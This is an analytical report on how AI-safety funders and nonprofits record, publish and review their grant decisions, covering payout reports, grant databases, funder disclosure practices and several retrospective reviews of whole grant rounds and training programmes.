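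Some of its entries are about missing records. Between 2017 and 2019 the centre ran a programme called EA Grants without keeping well-organised records of applications or decisions, and staff sometimes promised grants orally without fully documenting them. Probably nobody can now reconstruct a complete list of those decisions. The centre promised several times to assess the grants publicly but never did. It also promised a detailed review of a 2016 fellowship, did not deliver it, and eventually decided that too much time had passed for a review to be worthwhile. Busy staff can easily postpone reviews, which is one reason to set the review date and name the reviewer when making the decision.

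80,000 Hours has listed its own mistakes going back to 2012, and outsiders would never have found some of them. Before 2019, for example, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of certain biological research. The person being advised then published work they later regretted because it might contribute to dangerous technology. The list also includes hundreds of hours spent on abandoned office searches and a mix-up over free books.

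The charity 80,000 Hours said its most important discovery of 2019 was an error in how it measured its own success. It had counted career changes that it believed it had caused. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, helped find the error by contacting some of the people who had made the most valuable changes and asking in more detail what they would have done without the charity. Some gave it much less credit than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its effect on these changes by a factor of two. The charity then adopted a stricter standard, which five of its top-rated cases failed.

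In April 2026, 80,000 Hours still described its mistakes page as a selection it might add to. By August, the charity had posted a notice that it no longer actively maintained the page, had last updated it in early 2023, and now did its public thinking in organisational reviews. Its review for 2023 to mid-2025 lists its main changes, including a new chief executive and a narrower focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

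The Sentience Institute, a research organisation with a similar mistakes page, leaves out a few mistakes to protect people's privacy. That is a good reason, and readers at least know that something is missing. But even a complete mistakes page couldn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't list successes or decisions that drew little attention to compare the mistakes with.

Announcements of a new strategy are more like registry entries, because organisations write them near the time of the decision. When 80,000 Hours chose to concentrate on AGI, it published its reasons, acknowledged downsides, and explained why some people would disagree. They might expect AGI later, think it less dangerous, or have more faith in the charity's older strategy of covering many causes. Anyone reviewing the decision later can start from that post. But organisations tend to announce changes, so a board's decision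 to reject one usually goes unannounced.

Retrospectives on single projects depend even more on the author's choice. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours published results for the first two long videos from its new video programme. Including staff time, they had cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour of viewing. The staff had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video, and both videos did much better than expected. These numbers are useful, but readers learned the forecast and the result together, so they can't tell whether anyone wrote the forecast down beforehand. They also can't tell whether the charity would have published a post if the videos had done badly.

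People also write about failures. Coordinal Research, a start-up that tried to build a platform for automated AI safety research, wound down in 2026, and its founder published a frank postmortem. The company had raised $125,000, and the founder had parted from two co-founders, one after the other. In a final push, the company spent about $30,000 on computing and raised its system's average score on a benchmark of AI research tasks from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month. But a friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it. Coefficient Giving then turned down a proposed budget of $1 million, saying the founder had too little research experience.

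Lists of grants don't include details like that last one, a refusal and the reason for it. Readers have only the applicant's account, though, and Coefficient Giving may have had other reasons. The founder also suggested that small grants can do more harm than good, because they keep a project alive without giving it enough money to succeed. This may be right, but the evidence is one company. Testing it would require comparing many small grants, including those whose recipients never wrote a postmortem. Founders who are still applying to the same few funders have a strong reason not to write one.

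Asking experts does not solve the problem. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* (2024) drew on interviews with people in the field. One complaint was that some researchers, such as those at MIRI, had been too secretive about their results. Experts know of more decisions than bystanders do, but when asked about mistakes, they still name the ones that come to mind.

Because all of these accounts are voluntary, an organisation that publishes ten mistakes can look worse than one that publishes none, though it may only be more honest. If readers judge it harshly, other organisations will learn not to publish their own mistakes. A rule requiring every organisation to record the same kinds of decision would reduce this penalty, since all of them would have failures to show.

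### What outsiders have compiled

Outsiders have made the most progress with grants, because funders publish many of them. Vipul Naik began the Donations List Website in January 2017 to track gifts by foundations and by individuals, mostly people in the effective altruism and rationality communities. Rice, who helped build the site, described its features in *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback*, ahead of a launch planned for the end of 2019. Users could look up every recorded gift from one donor to one recipient. Rice had used the site to look for money that reached MIRI indirectly, through organisations and people that Open Philanthropy had funded.

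The site did not systematically record why donors gave. Rice listed doing so as a possible improvement and noted that donors' reasoning was scattered across blog posts, comments and articles. A reviewer could use the site to draw a sample of gifts but would have to search for the reasons behind each one. The site also had no firm schedule for updates.

The *EA Grants Database* is simpler. A script collects whatever the main funders publish, so the site is easy to maintain but has the same gaps as its sources. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* wrote that Open Philanthropy's own database might be missing up to half of the funder's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

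Longterm Wiki was more ambitious. The founder of QURI, a small group that builds software for making estimates, used language models to write an encyclopedia of AI risk and the organisations working on it. It had thousands of grant entries, but some failed the wiki's own checks against their sources, and any percentage without a citation could be a model's guess. Nobody has actively maintained it since May 2026. The founder has since taken a job at Google DeepMind, and *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* does not list Longterm Wiki among the projects that will keep running.

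In 2026 Manifund built another database, Trace, because its staff found none of the existing ones complete enough. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients, going back to 2003. Where a funder has not published an amount, Manifund enters a rough estimate and labels it as an estimate. Anyone can download the grants or submit corrections. Trace is probably the best of these databases for sampling AI safety grants. A reviewer could draw 100 at random today, but the sample would not include refusals or grants that outsiders don't know about.

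Outsiders have compiled much less about decisions other than grants. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* covers one organisation, with focused coverage only up to November 2021. Someone could write similar histories of other groups from public posts and news reports, and could recover many dates and announcements, but seldom the options a board rejected or the odds it had in mind. Only the people making a decision can record those, and they have to do it before they know the result.

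## What do funders publish about the grants they make?

Funders know far more about their grants than outsiders can piece together, and most of them publish some of it. A funder can publish a list of its grants, which lets outsiders count them and draw a sample. It can also publish its reasons for making them, so that readers can judge each grant by what the funder believed at the time. Some of the other information it can disclose is which applications it refused and what resulted from the grants it made.

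A funder can publish any one of these without the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which announces the blog's own grants, reports 654 applications and 42 grants. It also gives some general reasons for rejections, such as conflicts of interest, a shortage of money and too little time to evaluate an idea properly. It doesn't identify any of the 612 rejected applicants, so readers can see how selective the programme was but can't check whether it turned down good projects.

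A payout report is a funder's published account of what it funded in a given period, sometimes with its reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports varied widely in style over the years, and some are much more useful to a later auditor than others.

### What an auditor can do with a reason

The fund explained little about its earliest grants. Its managers began to write more in 2018, and by early 2019 some of their explanations were long. For the first round of 2019, worth $923,150, the manager most in favour of each grant usually wrote the case for it. One manager tried to give the real reasons for each decision, even when other arguments would have been easier to defend in public, and included the biggest doubts.

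Some of these doubts would help an auditor. The same manager recommended paying a doctoral student to work on "impact measures", ways of getting an AI to avoid large side effects, but thought it very unlikely that this research would solve the central problems of AI alignment. The manager was backing the student's way of working, and would probably have refused without the support of other researchers. An auditor who found years later that impact measures had led nowhere could see from the write-up that the manager foresaw this, and that the grant is better judged by what the student went on to do.

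Another grant paid for copies of the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* as prizes for 650 young mathematicians. The manager considered how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad medallists were the right readers, and whether the team could deliver. The manager didn't know the team and called this the weakest part of the case. If the books had never arrived, an auditor could have seen that the manager knew of the risk and accepted it.

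Long reports also contained weak reasons. Another manager justified grants to three independent researchers on the foundations of AI safety in much the same way, writing that the direction was promising and that the manager had learned a lot from talking to the person. That gives an auditor little to check. But the manager also wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would assess the work, so an auditor knows whom to ask. The manager also disclosed having founded a company with one of the three, which a list of names and amounts would not have shown.

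EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795 in both short and long entries, beginning with a line for each. One line reads "Anonymous ($33,000): Working on AI safety research, emphasizing AI learning from human preferences." From this line alone, an auditor could count the grant and add $33,000 to a total. To judge the decision as part of a random sample, the auditor would have to find someone who still had the fund's files.

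A longer entry explains a grant of $200,000 to David Krueger, who was setting up an AI safety research group at Cambridge. The fund manager who wrote it estimated that the group's graduates would be better prepared than students from other labs, and that "they will save somewhere between 6 months and a year of time". The manager also saw a risk that Krueger would spend the money on students the fund would not have chosen, and a risk that senior researchers would become so plentiful that another lab mattered less. An auditor could test these predictions by interviewing the graduates, looking at who joined the group and counting how many other safety labs had opened. The fund also expected to get up to $120,000 back if the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported Krueger too, which anyone with both funds' records could check.

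The same report shows that a funder can withhold a grantee's name and still publish its reasons. An anonymous doctoral student at Oxford received $41,869 for expenses such as office equipment, meal replacements and a cleaner. The manager guessed that $20,000 a year would buy two to eight extra hours of productive work a week, or about $50 to $200 an hour. The manager would happily pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, would lean towards paying $100, and would lean against paying $200. By this reasoning the grant could have been anything from a bargain to slightly too expensive, and the student's estimate of the hours gained would help to determine which.

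Even these reports were filtered. The fund showed every write-up to the grantee before publishing it, so managers had a reason to soften doubts about someone's ability. When public reporting was a problem, the fund could refer the applicant to private donors instead. It referred two grants worth $120,000 to private donors in the period covered by the May 2021 report, but did not say whether privacy was the reason. Such referrals make the public list incomplete, and the missing grants are likely to be the more sensitive ones.

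### Why the explanations shrank

EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) warned that the fund's write-ups were getting shorter because it was making more grants and its managers had limited time. The fund planned to give most grants a single sentence from then on, and to write more about large or particularly interesting ones.

In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and made 263, worth about $9.1 million. Most of its managers had other jobs and generally gave the fund three to ten hours a week. The chair stopped requiring detailed reports and relied on EA Funds' public database instead. She also let applicants keep their grants out of public reports altogether, which she thought had brought in some good applications that the fund would not otherwise have received.

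She had hoped that individual managers would keep publishing their reasons voluntarily. Only one did, and she later thought it obvious that managers wouldn't without encouragement. She still defended the choice because the fund could spend its time either informing the wider community or making more good grants, and she cared more about the grants, though she accepted that others might disagree.

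It is hard to say whether she was right, because nobody measured how long write-ups delayed applicants or how much they helped readers. She could see the applications waiting for an answer, while the people who might have learned from a write-up were scattered and mostly didn't know what they were missing. The fund did start publishing reports again, but the one that listed the video game in a single line gave longer explanations for fewer than one grant in twenty, and the fund's managers chose which ones.

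### Retiring a name

When the fund closed in August 2026, its managers thought donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money, so they kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining balance. Most of that was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The rest of the balance, about $1 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund under a new full-time head, Lowe Lundin.

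The outgoing lead saw the old fund's record as the work of particular people. The lead hoped that a new name would make donors and applicants treat the successor fund as a fresh start, and that Lundin could then build a record and be judged on it.

If track records belong to individuals, an auditor needs to know who recommended each grant. The May 2021 report groups its long write-ups by manager, so a reader could follow one person's judgement from grant to grant, which isn't possible with a list of only recipients and amounts.

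The Transformative AI Fund has promised to publish more than its predecessor did in its later years. It will list public grants in EA Funds' database and plans to publish reports, quarterly at least at first, that break its grants down by subject and size and include some assessment of their impact. The reports will also contain "representative" write-ups of what the fund supported and why. If the fund and a grantee agree to keep a project private, the fund will leave it out of the database but still count it in the totals. If the fund reports private grants as a separate total, outsiders will be able to see how much of its grantmaking is private.

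The fund has a lot of discretion over which grants it calls "representative." Managers who pick typical grants by intuition will probably pick ones they can explain well. Choosing a few at random each quarter would take no more writing and would give readers less reason to suspect bias.

Lundin promised the first report before the end of 2026, with figures on how quickly the fund answers applicants, and asked readers to judge the fund by its reports rather than its launch announcement. A search in early December 2026 found no report, though the deadline had not passed. EA Funds' donor page, *Transformative AI Fund*, says the team tracks the outcomes of applications but does not promise to publish them for each grant.

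### How the main funders compare

The table shows what each funder discloses to the public as of December 2026. The entries for the Transformative AI Fund are promises.

| Funder | List of grants | Reasons | Refusals | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Public database, with gaps | For selected grants | None listed | Remarks in yearly reviews |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Most recommendations, with amounts | None from the fund; some evaluators publish their own | Some projects it would support with more money | None in its 2025 announcement |
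| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | Most grants | Often long until 2021, later for a few grants | Acceptance rate | Occasional remarks |
| Transformative AI Fund | Public grants | "Representative" write-ups | No promise | Some assessment of impact |
| Lightcone Commons | None found | Optional, and only for users of the platform | None found | Too early |
| Manifund's regranting programme | Every grant | Comments on many larger grants | None | None on its dashboard |
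| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | Number of recipients | In a report for large donors, if at all | None | In the same report, if at all |

Coefficient Giving's grants are hard to count, both because its database has gaps and because it advises other donors. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it told applicants in its call for AI governance proposals that a strong project might get money from Good Ventures, its main partner, or from any of more than 20 other donors. Its staff may therefore have chosen some grants that are listed under another donor's name or not listed anywhere. Staff have also warned that it declines most opportunities, for many reasons, and that outsiders can't tell from a refusal alone which reason applied. In 2018, Open Philanthropy decided against reviewing each of its grants.

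The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes unusually detailed numbers about its grants but almost no reasons for them. It advises Jaan Tallinn through the "S-Process", in which evaluators, called recommenders, enter curves showing how valuable they think each further dollar to a project would be. Tallinn enters similar curves for how much he trusts each recommender. Software then divides the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous, recommended $34.33 million in grants, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected.

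The recommenders worked in three groups, called tracks, and the announcement breaks down each sum by track. The breakdown shows that $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came from the Freedom Track, but the institute's president, Nate Soares, was a recommender on the Main Track. It also shows that the three people on the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, though the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million.

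The announcement doesn't explain why. It gives the purpose of nearly every grant as "General support". It marks the $667,000 recommendation for the biotech company Ovelle Bio to show that at least two recommenders publicly objected, but leaves out their objections.

Some grants may have no single rationale that could be published. The software includes a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. This average produced $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research organisation, so no individual chose that sum. An auditor would need all twelve sets of curves to trace it, and the fund lets each recommender decide whether to share theirs.

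A few recommenders explain their recommendations. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz of the Freedom Track described organisations he thought worth supporting, drawing on the 2024 and 2025 rounds. He warned that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, even after spending well over the required hours. Readers can't tell from the post which applicants he turned down, because it includes some organisations that never applied and omits any that asked to be left out.

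The Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes information about projects it nearly funded, which is rare. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists, for other donors, what the recommenders would have supported if Tallinn had provided more money. An auditor could compare the projects that were barely funded with those that just missed out, although some of those that missed out will have found money elsewhere, perhaps because they were on this list.

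Lightcone Commons grew out of the same software and may end up with the best of the written records that the public can't read. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that evaluators must rank projects and are strongly encouraged, but not required, to give reasons. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, which gives them an incentive to explain their rankings, since funders are more likely to trust someone who does. By default, all funders and evaluators on the platform can see the rankings. Evaluators choose who can read their explanations, and the widest setting includes everyone on the platform except the applicants.

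In later rounds, evaluators will also be able to see earlier comments on organisations that reapply, if the commenter has shared them widely. That would help evaluators learn from past decisions, and an outside auditor with access could learn from them too. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million and planned to announce the recommendations by about 23 October 2026. A search in early December found no public list of them.

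Manifund is much more open, though it operates on a smaller scale. Its *Where regrantors give* is a public dashboard of 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in total, made by its 22 individual regrantors. It names the regrantor behind every grant and quotes comments on the larger projects. Some comments do little more than praise the project, but others are more useful. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, who gave $25,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons, admitted that he had planned to fund individual researchers studying AI systems that scheme against their users instead.

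The dashboard still lists grants to projects that later failed. Two regrantors gave Coordinal Research, the start-up that wound down in 2026, a total of $15,000 in April 2025. The entry doesn't mention the closure, so a reader would have to find the founder's postmortem to learn what happened. The dashboard also counts each payment separately, so one regrantor's two payments to the same project in the same month appear as two grants.

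Of the large funders in the table, Longview publishes the least about its grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* gives only the number of organisations the fund supported between December 2024 and September 2025 (18) and the kinds of work they do. Longview offers a report on these grants to people considering donating more than $100,000. It has decent reasons for discretion, since some of the money goes to advocacy and a published argument for a grant could embarrass the recipient. But large donors who have read the report also have some reason to keep criticism private, and nobody else can check whether the report is fair.

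A funder can usefully explain a grant in a few sentences. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, did this for a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition. It said that tests of the same AI model can give different scores because testers don't record their conditions, and that the coalition had built a standard format for recording them. The grant would pay for a public dashboard where policymakers and researchers could compare results. Anyone can check later whether the dashboard exists and, with more effort, whether policymakers use it.

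### Governments and companies

Governments and AI companies fund some AI safety research. The largest public programme to report a full round is probably the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the project gave £27 million to 60 projects in its first round, after more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It therefore turned down at least 740 applications and accepted no more than 7.5%. These figures show how selective the programme was, but not what the reviewers thought of any project.

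AI companies are paying for part of this research. Cummings (2026) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that OpenAI had committed $7.5 million and that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were also backing the project. These companies may not welcome some of the research. Published reasons and a list of the rejected topics would help readers see whether the companies' interests influenced the choices.

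Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names recipients of a fund of more than $10 million, set up in late 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first and announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. An auditor may be unable to find the reasons for the early grants if the files were not transferred when the fund changed managers.

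### Do the funders have criteria at all?

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, accused the main funders of having no formal criteria for most of their AI governance grants. He said they relied on informal, subjective judgement, and that their staff, who mostly had research backgrounds, tended to fund research because it was familiar. He had a lot at stake, because Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic had all turned CAIP down, and it had stopped operating for lack of money. He also wanted funders to spend more on advocacy, which was CAIP's own work.

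He did have relevant experience from five years of running grant competitions for homelessness services. Judges used a written scoring guide. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. The organisers published the final scores, so applicants could see why they had won or lost.

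The AI safety funders sent CAIP short letters. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills, and wrote that CAIP did not meet an especially high bar for groups that lobby. Longview wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to mainly deferring to people in Washington. None of the letters contained a score or a benchmark. Two other applicants had similar complaints about Open Philanthropy.

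He sent a draft to all five funders a week before publishing. Several people corrected facts, but he thought none of them answered his main point. In earlier conversations, some grantmakers had defended their methods. One at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and said theirs deliberately employed people with different principles. Another had once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they averted, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. By 2025 this manager had concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to make their best guess.

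A third grantmaker worried that applicants would game any published target. If funders counted meetings with members of Congress, advocacy groups might schedule hundreds of pointless ones. CAIP's head answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total score if they wrote down their reasons. He compared this to restaurant inspections, where cleaning the kitchen is usually the easiest way to pass.

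Another reply addressed his argument that funders with too little time should hire more people. A longtime manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said that very few competent people want to make grants full-time. Assessing a candidate's judgement takes as long for a quarter-time job as for a full-time one. Funders also hesitate to offer high salaries because people are quick to suspect charities of enriching their own staff.

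Some funders did have formal criteria, although a critic had charged that there were none. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and the cost-effectiveness of the budget, though it weighed them "holistically". At the Long-Term Future Fund, the manager responsible for an application scored it from −5 to +5. Others could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. The critic did show that applicants saw neither the weights nor the scores, but nobody could tell from rejection letters how much the funders had written down internally.

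He also offered no evidence that scoring guides lead to better grants, and they may well not in a field where nobody agrees on what success looks like. But even a poor scoring guide leaves a record of what grantmakers thought before they knew the results. The Long-Term Future Fund published a small part of such a record in 2021, when it reported that four of its six managers had given one grant the highest possible score. If the fund's other scores survive, publishing them without names would let someone test whether the highest-scoring grants turned out better than those that barely passed.

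### Faster decisions at the largest funder

Since that dispute, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has begun to decide much faster. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its work on both subjects reported that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

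Coefficient Giving is in a hurry because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to use the money well. Staff have shortened their investigations and removed steps that caused delay. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved one initial grant of $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. The grant will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

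The announcement does not mention public write-ups, so their future is unclear. It also does not state whether staff now write less for each other. They might, since convincing one colleague takes a less elaborate case than convincing several, and shorter investigations leave less to write up. But the old process may have produced many documents that nobody needed, and a page written in the week of the decision could be more honest than a polished report written months later.

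The Long-Term Future Fund's explanations shrank to a line when the number of its grants rose nearly eightfold, and the same could happen at Coefficient Giving as it grows. But the Fund's managers were part-time. Coefficient Giving has full-time staff, although it too describes their time as the main limit on its growth. Much of that growth also comes from larger grants. In 2026 it made most of the grants of over $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks. The biggest AI safety grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A thorough public explanation of that one grant would cover nearly as much money as Coefficient Giving committed to this whole area of work in 2024.

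## What have reviews of every grant in a round found?

Even a thorough explanation of a grant covers only what the funder expected. Learning what happened requires a grant retrospective, a review of what became of grants already made. If the review covers every grant in a round, it also gives a failure rate.

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere reviewed every grant from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. These rounds were more speculative than the fund's first grants, which had gone mostly to established organisations, and some of their grants had drawn scathing criticism at the time. By 2021, every grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

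### Quick searches on 23 grants

Sempere ran a brief search for each grantee on Google and on two forums where people discuss this kind of work, the EA Forum and LessWrong. He consulted few other people, partly to save money and partly to see how much an outsider could find out. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 like this:

| Result | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
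|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, Sempere answered that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's write-up, or something of similar value if the plan had changed. Six grants did better than expected and six did worse, and one commenter took this balance as a sign that the fund had judged its grantees' prospects about right. That may be so, but Sempere was working out in 2021 what the fund had expected two years earlier, and he already knew the results, so outcome bias could easily have affected his judgments.

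Sempere published two of his verdicts as examples. One was on a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, at less than ten cents a view. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that the videos' value depended on whether they produced researchers or donors, which he couldn't measure.

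The other example was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin reported that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere rated the grant "as successful as expected", but he doesn't read Russian and found the project hard to evaluate, so he relied heavily on Matyuhin's account.

Sempere showed the remaining verdicts to some of the fund's managers, and a few found them useful, but he did not publish them. He expected some grantees to find a public evaluation unfair, stressful or unwelcome. A bad review might make grantees who had produced nothing feel worse and lead other people to treat them poorly, although most of them had probably taken a reasonable risk that didn't pay off. His verdicts were also speculative, and a mistake could do a grantee a lot of harm. He recognised that publishing the verdicts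 would help others understand the fund, and asked forum readers what they thought. One grantee from 2019 volunteered to have their evaluation published.

These are good reasons, but they mean outsiders can't check the verdicts, some of which were wrong. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Sempere counted two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones in his review of the fund. In a similar review of ten prize-winning forum posts, he found significant errors in at least three. Removing the names would not have made the verdicts safe to publish, because anyone could have matched the amounts to the fund's public list.

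### What the missing grants could change

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, if the six grants with very little information are counted as failures. If all six met expectations, the share would be 17 of 23 (74%), so the true share is between 48% and 74%. Including the five omitted grants would widen this range, because they too could have met expectations or fallen short.

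| Did at least as well as expected | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 23 grants, by number | 48% | 74% |
| 23 grants, by money | 41% | 76% |
| All 28 grants, by number | 39% | 79% |
| All 28 grants, by money | 33% | 81% |

The range is wider when measured in dollars than in number of grants, because the six grants Sempere couldn't judge averaged about $48,000, against $30,000 for the other 17.

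The lowest figures are probably too low. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of public information about a grant as a sign that it had failed, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that several had apparently produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

All these limits also assume that the 17 verdicts are right. If Sempere's two significant mistakes had each caused a grant to be misclassified, the limits for the 23 grants would widen to 39% and 83%.

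Sempere summed up the result as "a 30 to 40% success rate". He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might suit a fund that makes risky bets in the hope of a few large successes. Another reader thought results this good meant the fund was taking too little risk.

Sempere didn't explain how he arrived at a success rate of 30 to 40%. Of the 23 grants, 26% beat expectations and 48% at least met them, so neither share falls in his range, but two other counts do. The rate is 35% (six out of 17) if success means beating expectations and the grants he couldn't judge are excluded. It is 39% by number and 33% by money if success means at least meeting expectations and all 11 unknown and omitted grants count as failures. Among the grants Sempere could judge, 65% at least met expectations. Someone who saw only his summary would probably conclude that most of the grants had failed, but he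 rated only six of them below expectations.

### Seventy-three grants in the grantees' own words

A funder can learn more than an outsider because it can ask its grantees what happened. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in 2025 for the first two rounds of ACX Grants, announced in late 2021 and early 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* has 73 entries, one for each grant, and puts the total cost at about $3 million. The money went to many causes, including deworming drugs, land value taxes, fish welfare and AI safety. Most entries are the grantee's own account, often with a comment by Alexander.

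Alexander received no update for 17 of the 73 grants (23%). An eighteenth is borderline because the request didn't reach the grantee. In the older round, 13 of 40 grantees sent nothing, compared with four of 33 in the newer one. Some never saw the request because it went to their spam folders. Alexander also withheld details of four other grants because the grantees wanted privacy or had not yet given permission.

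Five of the grants have AI work in their titles, and three of those have no update. Among the other grants, 21% have no update, but five cases are too few for a comparison. The three AI projects without updates did leave public evidence of their work. One grant had helped Luca De Leo get started in AI safety research, and he now runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. The Tarbell Fellowship for AI journalism had trained its first seven fellows and was working on its second class. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, publishes figures on its own impact.

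In most of the other cases, Alexander got the information himself from a website, a LinkedIn profile or an earlier report. There were only three grants on which he had nothing to report.

Going through the full list also turned up a success Alexander had missed. He had funded a project to repeat new psychology studies and then lost track of it. It had been running for years and had completed 11 replications, nine of which confirmed the original result. If even the funder can forget a grant like this, critics arguing from memory are unlikely to count it.

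Alexander didn't rate the grants, and some would have been hard to rate. One paid for a campaign to bring approval voting to Seattle's primary elections. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, possibly to split the vote, and that reform narrowly won. Alexander asked whether this was a success but didn't answer. Another grant went to a team that set out to build software for checking the design of drug trials and made its method millions of times more efficient. The team switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 came out, so a count of AI safety grants by title would leave it out.

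As a rough check on the whole programme, Alexander valued the start-ups that came out of it at about $50 million. An early investor would typically own 5% of that, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to such start-ups, so if the charitable grants did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. He didn't treat this as a real estimate, since much of the start-up value came from a single company.

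Both reviewers noticed that established people did better. Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed were more successful. Alexander was disappointed to find that people with recognised credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. Established people also leave more public traces for a reviewer to find, which may explain part of the difference. Alexander thought that applicants who wrote well had turned out to be good choices, though he admitted that this was a self-serving conclusion for a writer. But his main evidence was progress reports, and people who write good applications probably write good progress reports too. The lobbying groups impressed him most, but he worried that lobbyists may just be better than scientists at sounding successful.

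### Following up whole intakes

Training programmes are better placed than most funders to review their work, because they admit people in groups and hold the names and scores of the applicants they turned away. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, checked what 17 of them publish. None had published any comparison group, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave the full cost of each successful outcome.

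AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on a research project with a mentor for a few weeks, was the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. But *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) discloses that both directors of the reviewing firm, Arb Research, had attended the camp. Holton, who had not attended, carried out the investigation, and the organisers could comment on a draft.

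Only 24 of 249 past participants answered the survey, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. On its own this is very weak evidence, because the share of all participants for whom the camp was pivotal could be anywhere from 1.6%, if it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't answer, to 92%, if it was pivotal for all of them.

Holton and Yagudin therefore also traced 101 participants from three camps, whether or not they had answered. Of these, 21 had first published research on AI or AI safety after the camp. Eight of the 21, or 7.9% of everyone traced, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly changed direction. Holton had expected to find hardly any such cases. His final estimate, with 70% confidence, was that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp. Each new researcher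 would then cost between $6,000 and $60,000, with $12,000 to $30,000 as the middle of the range.

BlueDot Impact reached a similar number when it looked into 342 people who took its 2022 course on AI safety. It found 123 of them working roughly full-time in the field, up from 18 before the course. But 85 of the 105 newcomers had already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied. BlueDot believed most of the other 20, about 6% of the intake, would not be in the field without the course. It also thought the course had helped many of the 85 find useful jobs sooner, which may well be true but is harder to check.

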